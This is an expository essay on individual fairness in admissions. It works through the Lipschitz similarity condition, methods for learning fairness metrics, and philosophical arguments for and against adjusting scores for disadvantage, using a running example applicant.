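In this framework, a decision rule gives each applicant a chance of admission instead of a plain yes or no. The rule treats similar people similarly if it meets the Lipschitz condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every two applicants x and y

M(x) stands for the chances that the rule gives x, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. In the simplest version, where the only outcomes are admission and rejection, D is the difference between their chances of admission. If Jo is at distance 0.05 from another applicant, their chances can differ by at most 5 percentage points. This is only an upper limit, so a college may give very different people the same chance.

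Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure to be fair to individuals should be provable from finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition meets this requirement because a single pair of applicants can prove a violation.

A sharp cutoff breaks the condition. In the running example, let the distance between two applicants be the difference between their SAT scores divided by 1200, the width of the scale, so that no distance exceeds 1. Applicants with 1249 and 1250 are then 1/1200 apart, and their chances may differ by no more than this, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. But a cutoff of 1250 gives the first applicant no chance and guarantees the second a place. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) cites a similar complaint by Johnson and Jordan that the legal maxim of treating like cases alike,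 if put in a similar mathematical form, would forbid a minimum driving age.

Many rules meet the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. The selector picks the one that costs it least:

minimise the average, over all applicants x, of Σ P(x gets outcome a) × L(x, a)

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and L(x, a) is the selector's loss when x gets outcome a, such as the loss from rejecting someone who would have done well. Both lines are linear in the chances, or become so after a standard rewriting, so the problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming.

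Suppose the college has 178 places for 1,000 applicants from each group and wants to maximize the total score of those it admits. Its best rule under the condition is a lottery that gives applicants scoring below about 968 no chance and everyone else a chance of (score − 968)/1200.

| | Cutoff of 1250 | Best rule under the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with a score of 1250 | 100% | 23.5% |
| Jo's chance (1160) | 0% | 16% |
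| Admitted from A | 159 | 123 |
| Admitted from B | 19 | 55 |
| Average score of those admitted | 1325 | 1196 |

B gains 36 places, although the college has made no adjustment for group, because a gradual rule depends less on the upper tails of the two curves, where B has few applicants. But the average score falls by about 130 points.

Both effects depend on dividing by 1200, which the framework doesn't require. When the college chooses the metric's scale, it is already deciding how much scores should matter. If it divided by 300 and capped distances at 1, chances could climb from 0 to 100 percent over 300 points, which would be closer to a cutoff.

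### The largest gap between two groups

The condition protects pairs of people, but it also limits how differently a rule can treat two groups. The limit is the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. Friedler and colleagues use the same measure under the name Wasserstein distance.

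Dwork and colleagues prove that, among all rules that meet the condition, the largest gap between two groups' admission rates equals the Earthmover distance between them. The theorem requires that D is the plain difference in chances, that d is a metric in the strict sense (going from x to y through a third person is never shorter than going directly), and that no two people are more than 1 apart. Without the last requirement, the Earthmover distance is still an upper limit, but there may be no rule that reaches it. The same is true if the selector limits the ratio between two people's chances instead of the difference.

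The first half of the proof pairs every member of B with a member of A. Partners' chances differ by no more than the distance between them, so the two groups' average chances differ by no more than the average distance between partners. This holds for every pairing, so the difference between the groups can't exceed the smallest such average. The second half uses the theory of linear programming to show that some rule reaches this limit.

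In the running example, the pairing with the smallest average distance matches people of the same rank, who are on average 100 points apart. The largest possible gap in admission rates is therefore about 100/1200, or 8.3 percentage points. A rule that admits each person with probability (score − 400)/1200 produces this gap, admitting 58.3 percent of A and 50 percent of B.

For a selective college, limiting the percentage-point gap between groups' admission rates offers little protection. The lottery in the table admits 12.3 percent of A and 5.5 percent of B, a gap of only 6.8 points, but B's rate is less than half of A's and fails the four-fifths rule.

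### When the groups lie far apart

Dwork and colleagues use loan advertisements to show the problem with simply adding statistical parity to a selector's list of constraints. A protected group S makes up 10 percent of the population. A metric based on something like credit scores divides everyone into two tight, widely separated clusters. The low-credit cluster contains 90 percent of S and an equal number of people from T, the rest of the population.

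Under the Lipschitz condition, the lender must treat everyone in the low cluster about the same. Parity requires S, nearly all of whom are in that cluster, to see the better loan as often as T, nearly all of whom are in the other. Together the two constraints force the lender to treat the clusters almost alike, for instance by showing everyone the same random mix of advertisements, which makes credit scores useless. But without parity, a hostile lender could show the low cluster an insulting advertisement and drive away 90 percent of S while losing only 10 percent of T.

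The paper's solution, "fair affirmative action", keeps parity and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes the similar-treatment requirement between groups. The selector gives each member of S a set of counterparts in T, each with a probability. The counterparts of S as a whole must cover T evenly, and similar members of S must have similar counterparts. Among the assignments that meet these conditions, the selector uses the one with the smallest average distance between people and their counterparts. It then finds the best rule for T alone, using a loss that also counts the members of S who will share each person's treatment. Each member of S gets the average of their counterparts' chances.

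The method guarantees parity, within a small error set by the selector. It can violate similar treatment between the groups, but the average violation is no larger than the average distance between people and their counterparts. Relaxing similar treatment between groups makes sense if a selector knows less about how to compare a member of S with a member of T than about how to compare two members of the same group. The method is also meant to stop a selector from deliberately choosing weak members of S to meet its quota, since it is designed to match people with counterparts who resemble them.

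In the running example, that protection would be rather crude. Two B applicants 120 points apart are at distance 0.1, so at least 90 percent of their counterparts, weighted by probability, must be the same. A B applicant's chance of admission therefore cannot depend on the score as much as an A applicant's can. A scale that placed B applicants farther apart would help.

The other remedy changes the metric. Dwork and colleagues propose finding a new metric d′ that "best approximates" d while keeping the Earthmover distance between S and T small under d′. Every rule that meets the Lipschitz condition for d′ then comes close to parity. Their rationale, as described earlier, is that potential can be left "undeveloped because of unequal access to resources". It is therefore natural to change mainly the distances between the groups and at most rescale those within each group.

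Matching ranks, as in within-group norming, gives one such metric. It puts Jo at distance 0 from an A applicant with 1300. The Earthmover distance under d′ is zero, so the largest possible gap in admission rates falls from 8.3 percentage points to zero. But an A applicant and a B applicant who both scored 1250 go from distance 0 to 162.5 points apart, so their chances of admission may differ by up to 13.5 percentage points. If the college ran its lottery on the adjusted scores with the same 178 places, the B applicant would have a 32.5 percent chance and the A applicant a 19 percent chance. Jo's chance would rise from 16 to 23 percent.

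The college has to rescale, either by stretching the distances within B or by shrinking those within A. B applicants with scores of 1000 and 1120 are 120 points apart, while the A applicants who match them in rank, with 1100 and 1250, are 150 apart. If matched people are at distance 0, going from one A applicant to the other by way of B would be shorter than going directly, which is impossible in a metric.

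### Many metrics meet the same condition

Both choices give zero Earthmover distance, and so do some absurd choices. In each row below, the distance between two people is the gap between their scores after the change described, divided by 1200.

| How the college builds d′ | Largest possible gap in admission rates | A score at distance 0 from Jo's 1160 | Points between an A and a B applicant who both scored 1250 |
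|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.3 points | 1160 | 0 |
| Add 100 points to B | 2.0 points | 1260 | 100 |
| Match ranks, stretching B's scores | 0 | 1300 | 162.5 |
| Match ranks, shrinking A's scores | 0 | 1300 | 130 |
| Match B's strongest with A's weakest | 0 | 900 | 462.5 |
| Put everyone at distance 0 | 0 | any score | 0 |

The requirement that d′ stay close to d rules out the worst of these. Reversing the ranks matches people who were 230 points apart on average, compared with 100 for ordinary rank matching. But Dwork and colleagues don't specify how to measure closeness, so the selector has to decide, and some measures produce ties. For example, with groups of equal size, stretching B's distances and shrinking A's both change the distances within the affected group by 34 points on average, so a college that looked only at this average would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

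Someone also has to decide what counts as "small". Adding 100 points to B's scores qualifies if a remaining gap of 2 percentage points is small enough. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) sets out several versions of the distance between groups, all comparing people at the same within-group rank. One averages the gaps across ranks, another takes their root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight, and the strictest takes the largest gap at any rank. After a 100-point bonus, the average gap in the running example is 24 points and the root mean square is 30. But two standard deviations above the mean, where a selective college finds most of its students, the gap is 60. A college that used the average could call the groups close while they were still far apart among its strongest applicants.

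Forcing parity on groups that differ also tends to reduce fairness between individuals. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that this is more likely when the distance between the groups comes from a difference in averages than when it comes from a difference in spread. In the running example, nearly all of the distance comes from the averages.

We can use mathematics to check whether a metric brings the groups together, and to find the best metric once someone has defined "best". We can't use it to decide whether Jo should be treated as similar to a group A applicant who scored 1260 or one who scored 1300, because that depends on what she could have done with group A's schooling, or on how the college wants to share out its places.

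### Where a metric could come from

In practice, researchers often skip the question of which metric suits the problem. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) acknowledges that choosing a metric takes deep knowledge of the subject, then uses straight-line distance between people's recorded attributes "for simplicity". *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives an example of why that can fail: a young, obese person and an old, fit one have very different records but may have a similar risk of stroke.

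Dwork and colleagues expect machine learning to supply much of the metric within each group, and human judgement to be needed mainly for comparisons between groups. In metric labelling, one approach, a selector builds a metric for T from data and then places each member of S at the position of some member of T. An expert who knew both groups' schools might put Jo beside an A applicant with 1240. The alternative is to ask a panel of experts for the distances directly. But 2,000 applicants make almost two million pairs, so the practical problem is to find how few questions would be enough.

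Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, reduce the number of questions by weakening the guarantee. Experts judge a random sample of pairs, and the selector chooses a large collection of comparisons, each of which is a set of pairs of people. For every comparison C in the collection, the rule f must satisfy

average of |f(x) − f(y)| over C ≤ average of d(x, y) over C + τ

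where τ is a small tolerance. The sample has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a selector can include a great many, as long as none is too rare.

Kim and colleagues explain why the comparisons must go beyond broad groups such as races. Suppose a lender uses already adjusted credit scores, and one group still has better credit on average. A rule that compares only the two whole groups could favour even unqualified members of the group with better credit over qualified members of the other. Including a comparison between the qualified members of each group would prevent that. But the guarantee concerns averages. If people in some comparison are 0.01 apart on average and τ is also 0.01, the rule keeps at least 80 percent of those pairs within 0.1 of what the metric allows, but Jo could be in one of the remaining pairs.

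Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. People find it hard to say that two applicants are 0.17 apart, but easier to say whether Jo is more like Lee or more like a third applicant. The method therefore picks a reference person r and uses mostly easy questions to put everyone else in order of distance from r. A few numerical answers then turn the order into distances. For any two people x and y, the estimate is

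d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

Apart from a small rounding error, this estimate never exceeds the true distance. An underestimate is safe because it makes the Lipschitz condition stricter. For 2,000 applicants, the method needs on the order of 22,000 easy comparisons and a few dozen numerical answers. But two people who differ from r in opposite ways can seem identical, which would force the college to treat them alike for no good reason. Adding more reference people reduces this problem.

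The main version of the method uses one arbiter, or several who agree about everything, and assumes their judgments never change. Ilvento also has a version that tolerates limited errors and answers of "too close to call". *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) notes that some other methods need no metric but depend on someone who can spot unfair decisions.

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) ask people only which pairs of individuals deserve equal treatment. Where two groups are too different to compare directly, they rank each group separately and link people in the same quantile, such as the top tenth. One reason they give is that applicants can pay to retake the SAT and report only their best score. An algorithm then gives each person a new representation, so that both linked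 people and people with similar records are close together.

They tested this on simulated admissions data in which a privileged group's test scores and other supporting credentials were one standard deviation higher. The simulation assumed that the groups were equally able, so the extra points reflected no extra ability, and the simulated judge linked people by their rank within their own group. Under these assumptions, the new method predicted who would finish graduate school more accurately than the original data did. This shows that matching ranks for fairness can also improve accuracy when equal ranks mean equal ability, but it provides no evidence about whether they do.

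Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes. They ask only whether person i is more like j or k, and assume that

P(expert answers k) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

so experts are usually right about clear cases and close to guessing on near ties. The method looks for a Mahalanobis distance, which weights people's attributes, and combinations of them, before measuring how far apart they are. Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. In their experiments, classifiers trained on the estimated metric were about as fair under the true one, with a difference of less than 1 percent. Some of the records were real, but the "true" metric was random and a computer simulated the answers.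 This is good evidence that the method can recover a metric that experts already have in their heads, but not that admissions officers have one.

The form of the distance also limits which adjustments the method can learn. If the attributes are a score and a marker for group B, a Mahalanobis distance can represent a fixed bonus by treating membership as worth 100 points. It cannot represent rank matching in the running example, where the bonus grows with the score, unless someone adds the product of the two as a third attribute. A modeller who leaves out that attribute could therefore rule out one of the main options before consulting an expert.

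*FairExpand* (2025) deals with network data in which similarity is known for only some pairs. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) considers communities with different standards. If each community limits only how much its own members' scores can differ from each other, a scoring rule could give everyone in one community a 0 and everyone in another a 1 without breaking any limit. Shah calls a rule for comparing people across communities "a further normative choice", and adjustments of the kind Jo needs depend on that choice.

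Shah also calculates how much more a college must change applicants' chances if it acts before knowing which standard applies. Suppose four applicants have chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One possible standard limits the difference between the first two to 1/6, and does the same for the last two. Another sets the same limit for the middle two. A college that knew which standard applied could comply by changing nobody's chance by more than 1/12. To satisfy both, it would have to change some chances by 1/4, three times as much. With n applicants, this ratio can be as high as n − 1. A college that tries to satisfy every plausible view of similarity may therefore give everyone nearly the same chance.

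### Whether the metric already contains the answer

Fleisher argues that the principle of treating similar people similarly cannot define fairness, because building the similarity metric requires already knowing what is fair. Two universities illustrate the argument. One trains a program on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The program predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because of possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Its metric treats a white applicant with 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250. Each university can construct a metric under which it meets the Lipschitz condition. Most people would judge the two policies very differently, but the idea of similarity does not explain why.

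The table of adjusted metrics supports the objection, since matching B's strongest applicants with A's weakest passes the same parity test as matching applicants of equal rank. Dwork and colleagues concede part of the point by allowing the metric to be society's best approximation to the truth. Fleisher replies that this openly relies on prior moral judgements, so the principle gives little guidance to someone who does not yet know what is fair.

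Asking human arbiters doesn't avoid the difficulty, because they may share a bias. Suppose each of 100 arbiters places B applicants 40 points too low on average, with a random error of 50 points. Averaging their answers cuts the random error to 5 points but doesn't change the 40-point bias. Fleisher therefore recommends also checking group rates, which can reveal a bias that nobody notices in individual comparisons.

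People's judgements may also fail to show which attributes belong in the metric. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 participants pairs of defendants with similar criminal records but opposite risk ratings. Participants judged the difference fair between 54 and 58 percent of the time, with no significant change when they also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. The paper still concludes that a similarity measure should include age and sex but not race. The judgements don't establish that conclusion, which also draws on participants' comments and legal arguments.

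Another of Fleisher's objections is that a college could reject everybody and still treat similar people similarly. This seems less serious for a college with an adjusted metric. It is true, but it only shows that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness, and a college that has to fill its places can't reject everybody. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) adds a more practical worry, that enforcing consistency everywhere can restrict predictions for some subgroups more than others.

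The other objection is that some values have no common scale. A committee cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions, when both have an SAT score of 1300. It still cannot choose after Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. Fleisher infers that Bridget must be as far from an ideal applicant as Claire was before the retake, and also as far as Claire is after it. No set of distances can satisfy both requirements, because the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal. But the inference treats distance from an ideal as a measure of merit, and the Lipschitz condition doesn't need a measure of merit. The committee could require Bridget's and Claire's chances of admission to stay within 5 percentage points of each other, both before and after the retake, without deciding who is better.

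The best reply to the main objection, which Fleisher considers and finds promising, is that a metric can collect many separate judgements about fairness and apply them consistently, even if it cannot produce them. On this view, a metric doesn't define fairness, but it still has a practical use. For example, a college that matches ranks to put Jo level with an A applicant at 1300 also puts a B applicant at 880 level with an A applicant at 950. If the college is unwilling to treat those two alike, it needs a different reason for what it did for Jo.

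## Moral arguments for and against correcting for disadvantage

A college that admits Jo with 1160 and rejects an A applicant with 1240 owes that applicant a reason. *Teaching Affirmative Action* (2018), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists three possible aims for such a preference: compensation for past wrongs, a level playing field now, and diversity in the future. A person can accept any one of these without the others. The right number of points depends on the aim, and some aims would apply even if Jo's 1160 were perfectly accurate.

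### Accuracy

The philosopher Michael Sandel describes one argument as correcting for the "testing gap". Coggle's *Arguing Affirmative Action*, a student's outline of Sandel's chapter, gives the main steps, which amount to this:

1. A college should admit the applicants with the most academic promise.
2. The same score shows more promise in someone who had fewer advantages.
3. So the college should interpret scores in light of applicants' backgrounds.

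In Sandel's example, an SAT score of 700 may mean more from a student who attended poor schools in the South Bronx than from a graduate of an elite private school in Manhattan.

The argument supports changing the score itself because it keeps the usual standard and only improves the measurement. If the test understates B's ability by 40 points, the argument justifies the 33-point bonus calculated earlier.

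But if the test has no bias, a college using the same calculation would take 11 points away from B applicants. Few people who make the argument would accept that deduction, which suggests that accuracy isn't their only reason. Opponents who defend raw scores as the most accurate measure are also relying on a principle other than accuracy if they refuse the deduction.

The second premise is a factual claim. Most of the evidence from later grades goes against it if "promise" means readiness, but Bleemer's results for Californians with high class ranks and low scores suggest that it has more support if "promise" means what a student could still become.

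### Fair equality of opportunity

John Rawls held that people with the same native talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. For college places, this means

P(place | talent, willingness, class) = P(place | talent, willingness)

*Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* contrasts this kind of principle with formal equality of opportunity, which only requires that positions go to the people who merit them. Rawls wrote almost nothing about affirmative action, but the argument from the principle is easy to construct:

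1. Equally talented and willing people should have equal prospects.
2. With the same talent and willingness but better schools, Jo would have scored higher.
3. Selecting on raw scores therefore gives her less than a fair chance.
4. So the college should add the points that her schooling cost her.

The size of the adjustment varies from person to person. Suppose the whole gap between A and B comes from schooling. Applicants in A average 1100, while B applicants average 940 if they went to poor schools and 1060 if they went to good ones. The argument then supports adding about 160 points for Jo, who went to a poor school, and about 40 for a B applicant from a good school. It also supports adding points for A applicants from poor schools.

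In 1962, Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who need to be very strong. Only rich families used to supply them. Reformers then open the job to anyone who wins a fair contest of strength, but the rich still win nearly every place because the poor are undernourished. Williams concluded that this equality of opportunity is empty.

The contest in that story measures strength correctly. Adding kilograms to a hungry candidate's score would select more warriors from poor families but would not make them stronger, so the fitting remedy is food. Similarly, fair equality of opportunity gives a direct reason to improve B's schools. It supports extra points only if the college can still provide what the schools did not, or if a place there matters so much to people's lives that they should have a fair chance of it regardless.

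Joseph Fishkin used Williams's example in *Bottlenecks* (2014) to question why so much should depend on one contest. He defines a bottleneck as a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many of the things they value. A society can help people through it or open ways around it. An adjusted SAT score helps Jo through. Admitting students by class rank, or letting them transfer from a community college, gives her another way in without anyone having to estimate what she would have scored at a better school. Fishkin's argument doesn't determine how many points to add, but it implies that adjustments are more urgent when a single score controls access to most good careers.

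### When unequal starting points call for equal rates

Hertweck and colleagues ask whether unequal starting points justify statistical parity. They begin with a view they attribute to Friedler and colleagues, that equal rates are right when the groups are equally able and a faulty measurement makes them look different. They then extend this view to groups born with equal potential that have developed different abilities.

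The argument for correcting for disadvantage as well as test errors is that applicants are responsible for neither. They don't control a test's errors, so it is unfair for those errors to count against them, and they don't choose their parents or neighbourhoods either. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from Reuben Binns in which women have worse loan records than men. The women need not be at fault, because lenders may have let men pay late without penalty, or women may more often be single parents, who find it harder to repay.

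Taken together, these points suggest a rule:

equal rates are required if and only if the groups have equal innate potential, and either the measurement is biased or upbringing has affected the groups unjustly

The word "unjustly" makes the rule depend on a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians think inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. Rawls allowed some inequalities that reflect talent, if social class doesn't influence them and the arrangement benefits the worst-off as much as possible. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading their children bedtime stories, even if the practice is more common in some cultures and raises those children's scores. On that view, a college has no duty to correct for the resulting gap.

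In the running example, the rule would require the full 130-point adjustment at a cutoff of 1250, regardless of how much of the gap came from test error and how much from unjust schooling.

Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule. They imagine a severe disorder that every fetus would be equally likely to develop if pollution did not raise the risk. Injustice has forced more mothers in a green group than in an orange one to live near chemical factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly who needs it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 green pregnancies need treatment and 10 of 1,000 orange ones do. Treating 25 in each group would leave 15 green children with the disorder and give 15 healthy orange children migraines. Equal treatment rates would benefit nobody, even though the groups had equal potential and the injustice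 is real.

In the flood-rescue case, by contrast, fairness seems to require more equal chances of rescue even if no one was treated unequally earlier in life. So the cause of a gap is not enough to decide whether to correct for it, and a selector also has to consider what people gain or lose from each decision.

University places are more like rescues than like the treatment, because most rejected applicants would have been glad to get in. But Hertweck and colleagues point out that a university too demanding for a student's skills might harm the student. The evidence on this mismatch matters because such harm would weaken one reason for equal rates.

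### Compensation

In "Preferential Hiring" (1973), Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferences for women and black people as amends for their exclusion from jobs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The community wronged these groups by shutting them out.
2. A community that has done wrong should make amends.
3. Jobs and places are a fitting way to make amends for exclusion from them.
4. So employers and universities may prefer members of these groups.

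Thomson mainly defended preferences between equally qualified candidates, though she suggested that the argument could go further. A preference that only breaks ties has very little effect. SAT scores go up in steps of 10, and in the running example about 16 A applicants and 4 B applicants would score exactly 1250. If the college had room for four of these 20, a lottery would give B about one place and a tie-break favoring B would give it all four. That is a gain of about three places, compared with the 46 places moved by the 100-point bonus.

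George Sher's 1975 version supports a larger adjustment. Sher argued that past wrongs can take away a person's ability to compete on equal terms, and that a preference can make up for this loss. The right adjustment is then the number of points the person lost because of the wrong. This is often the same amount that fair equality of opportunity supports, but Sher's argument applies only when a wrong caused the disadvantage. A student whose school closed after an earthquake has also lost points, but perhaps nobody owes her compensation.

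Both versions can apply even when the raw score is accurate. On Sher's account, Jo's accurate score of 1160 is evidence of what she lost. A college acting for this reason should keep 1160 on her record and accept B applicants with lower scores, since recording 1260 would hide the loss it wants to make up for.

The main objection is that preferential hiring helps well-educated women and minorities, who are the least likely to have suffered from past wrongs, at the expense of young white men, who are the least likely to have caused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001) attributes this objection to critics including Sher himself. Sher's individual measure can address the complaint about who benefits, because it gives no points to someone who lost none.

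Thomson argued that rejected white men may have profited from the community's wrongs without committing any. Mary Anne Warren likewise argued in 1977 that men who lose a job because of preferential hiring have probably gained from discrimination against women at other times. S. Kershnar objected in a 1999 article, summarised on PhilArchive, that receiving an unjust benefit creates no duty to compensate when the benefit was unavoidable and was mixed with hard work.

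Kershnar seems right that profiting from a wrong is a weak reason to make one applicant bear the whole burden of compensation. The applicants who lost places at Unicamp came from better-off homes, and those displaced in Texas seem to have suffered little, so the burden may be light, but that doesn't show that they should bear it. If the community owes the compensation, it could pay for 46 more places, and nobody from A would lose one.

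A college that corrects for disadvantage as a form of compensation also has to know that compensation is owed. In the *Bakke* case of 1978, Justice Lewis Powell rejected this defence of the medical school at Davis, which had reserved 16 of its 100 places for minorities. He accepted that a state may remedy the effects of identified discrimination but thought that a medical school was not competent to make the necessary findings. This objection concerns the competence of the institution, so it counts less against a legislature.

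### Integration

Elizabeth Anderson's *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) looks forward. Ethics Matters' *An Unfair Ending* (2017) explains that Anderson separates integration from compensation as a justification for affirmative action, though a policy can serve both. Her argument can be put this way:

1. Segregation cuts disadvantaged groups off from the contacts and institutions that lead to good positions, and leaves people in those positions ignorant of the groups they serve.
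2. Selective colleges supply many of the people in those positions.
3. Admitting more students from the excluded groups would reduce the separation.
4. So the colleges have a reason to prefer such applicants.

Jo then gets her place partly for other people's benefit, and she helps bring about integration. The argument can also support admitting a B applicant from a rich family, who would be a poor candidate for compensation.

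Suppose the college decides that 50 B students in a class of 178 would be enough. With 1,000 applicants from each group, it would have to add about 73 points to B's scores. If twice as many people from B applied, it would have to add only 35. The test and Jo's schooling are the same in both cases, so adding the points is a preference rather than a correction to the measurement.

Dropping a preference can have large effects. According to Dworkin's *Affirmative Action*, the University of Texas law school enrolled 31 black students in 1996 and four the next year, after a federal appeals court ruled against the school. So few students can do little to connect the legal profession with the people it serves.

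The third premise most needs testing, because students from different groups can attend the same college and rarely meet. A college that relies on this argument should be able to show that its students mix, or that its graduates serve people whom others neglect. It also needs a reason for the number of students it aims to admit from a group. Powell called it discrimination to seek a fixed share of places for a racial group only for its own sake.

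### Whether high scorers have a claim to a place

The first argument against correction comes from the applicants who lose places:

1. The college announced that it would admit people by score.
2. An A applicant with 1270 reached the announced standard.
3. An institution should honour expectations that it has created.
4. So the college wrongs this applicant by turning them away.

In a lecture also called *Arguing Affirmative Action*, Sandel applies to admissions Rawls's distinction between moral desert, which depends on virtue, and entitlement to legitimate expectations, which comes from an institution's rules. If a college publishes a bonus before anyone applies, as Unicamp did, no applicant is entitled to the result they would have got without it. An objection based on legitimate expectations has much more force in a case like New York's promotion exam for prison captains, where the state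 changed the grading after seeing the results. The objection therefore rules out retroactive and secret adjustments, but not ones published in advance.

Some critics go further and say the best qualified applicants deserve the places regardless of what the college announced. Sturm and Guinier report that opponents of preferences describe ordinary selection as fair because it treats all candidates as equals, and as functional because it picks the best.

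Thomas Nagel argues in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973) that justice does not require preferential treatment, but that such treatment is "not seriously unjust" either, because the system it departs from is already unjust. In *The Policy of Preference*, a version of the essay that Cambridge University Press put online in 2013, Nagel adds that this injustice comes from the large rewards society attaches to talents and credentials, and has nothing to do with racial or sexual discrimination. A high scorer may be the best person for the course without deserving the income and status it leads to.

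On its own, this reply excuses too much, because if the ordinary system is unjust, it would also justify departing from that system to favour the children of alumni. Nagel therefore needs a separate reason for favouring a particular group, such as reducing a serious social evil. He says that excluding black people was different because it marked them as inferior from birth. This distinction also answers Lisa Newton's 1973 charge that reverse discrimination repeats the injustice of Jim Crow.

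Ronald Dworkin gave a more complete answer in writing about *Bakke*, arguing that no set of abilities counts as merit in the abstract. Quick hands are a merit in a surgeon because they help patients. If a profession has good reasons to want members from B, belonging to B can count as a merit for the same kind of reason. In Dworkin's view, applicants have a right to have their interests weighed equally with anyone else's when the college designs its rules, but no right to rules that favour their particular strengths.

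Dworkin's answer defeats the claim that a high score alone earns a place, but the college must still show that its purpose is good and that the adjustment serves it. Alan Goldman took a middle view in the 1970s, arguing that the most competent candidate normally has a right to a position, partly because this rule gives people a chance to succeed through productive effort. But applying the rule where opportunities are unequal can compound the injustice, so Goldman allowed temporary departures that make later competition fairer. His argument supports a limited preference with an end date.

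### Judging individuals by group averages

If the points are meant to make up for lost schooling, a fixed bonus of 100 is about 60 too few for a group B applicant from a bad school and 60 too many for one from a good school. A group A applicant from a bad school gets nothing. Critics conclude that group preferences have the same fault they are meant to correct, because they depend on people's group membership and not on what happened to them. Sher and others made this objection to blanket preferences in the 1970s.

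Every selection rule relies on generalisations, as a cutoff of 1250 does when it treats everyone with 1160 alike. This is the usual reply, but it is weak because the score at least depends on something each applicant did. James Rachels gave a better reply in 1978. He accepted that preferences would be unjust to some white applicants, but argued that doing without them would be unjust to black applicants, since some white applicants are better qualified only because they did not face the same obstacles. Leaving scores alone also produces errors, so a college has to compare the errors under each rule.

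That comparison favours using individual information where a college can get it, so the objection is strong against fixed bonuses for lost schooling and much weaker against a good index of disadvantage. The objection barely applies to the argument from integration, because a B student with a comfortable upbringing can still help to integrate a college.

### People who will rely on the skill

Patients and employers need to know what someone can do now. It doesn't help a patient that the surgeon would have been excellent with a better childhood. If a selector is filling a job that starts immediately, and the raw score predicts how well candidates will do it, adding points for lost opportunity shifts the burden of the injustice to people who had no part in it.

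This is the best objection to correction in licensing and in some hiring, and Roemer accepts it for surgeons. It is weaker for college admissions, because students usually complete years of training and pass an unadjusted examination before they treat patients. Disadvantaged students at the University of California's medical schools, for example, scored lower than their classmates on the licensing exam, but their average score was comfortably above the pass mark.

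The objection does put a ceiling on any bonus:

largest bonus = cutoff − lowest score with which a student can reach the required standard

With a cutoff of 1250 and a minimum of 1100, it is 150 points, however strong the case for compensation.

The people whom selected candidates will later serve may also need things that the test does not measure. A town without a doctor may gain more from one who will move there than from one with a higher exam score. The medical school at Davis made this argument in *Bakke*, and Powell rejected it because the school offered no evidence that its programme would send doctors to such places. Any selector who gives this reason should be ready to supply that evidence.

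### Stigma

Brookings' *What Should the Supreme Court Do About Affirmative Action* reports that some supporters, like critics, fear that classmates will see the beneficiaries as second-raters. The suspicion would also fall on B students who needed no help. Under the 100-point bonus with a fixed number of places, 46 of the 65 B students got in only because of the bonus, and an observer cannot tell which ones. At Unicamp the suspicion would have been wrong about most students admitted with a bonus, because they didn't need it to get in.

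How much damage this does is an empirical question, but the studies of students' results at different colleges do not measure the damage. Rothstein and Yoon, who studied law schools, note that their method compares individual students while holding other students' places fixed. It therefore cannot detect harm that the mere existence of preferences does to every black student.

Defenders can reply that exclusion also carries a stigma. If a college admits 19 B students and 159 A students, people may draw an insulting conclusion about B from those numbers. Athletes and the children of alumni also receive preferences, apparently without the same suspicion, which suggests that some of the stigma comes from beliefs people already held about race. The objection is a reason to keep a preference small and explain it well, but refusing Jo a place to protect her reputation would require evidence of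 considerable harm.

### Whether beneficiaries would do better elsewhere

The mismatch hypothesis is the more serious claim that a preference can leave Jo worse off. She may struggle among better-prepared classmates, when at a less selective college she could have learned more and graduated. If so, a college that wants to help her should not admit her.

In 2004, the law professor Richard Sander made the best-known case that racial preferences can hurt the students they are meant to help. Among black students who entered American law schools in 1991, about 43 percent did not graduate or did not pass a bar exam within two years of graduating, compared with 17 percent of white students. Sander predicted that without racial preferences, the class entering in 2001 would have produced 7.9 percent more black lawyers. He expected that fewer black students would attend law school, but that those who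 did would go to schools that suited them better and pass the bar more often.

In *The Real Impact of Eliminating Affirmative Action in American Law Schools*, Chambers, Clydesdale and colleagues (2005) disagreed with Sander about the facts and predicted a fall of 30 to 40 percent instead. They agreed the failure rate was alarming, and said they would not support affirmative action as law schools then practised it if ending it would produce more black lawyers.

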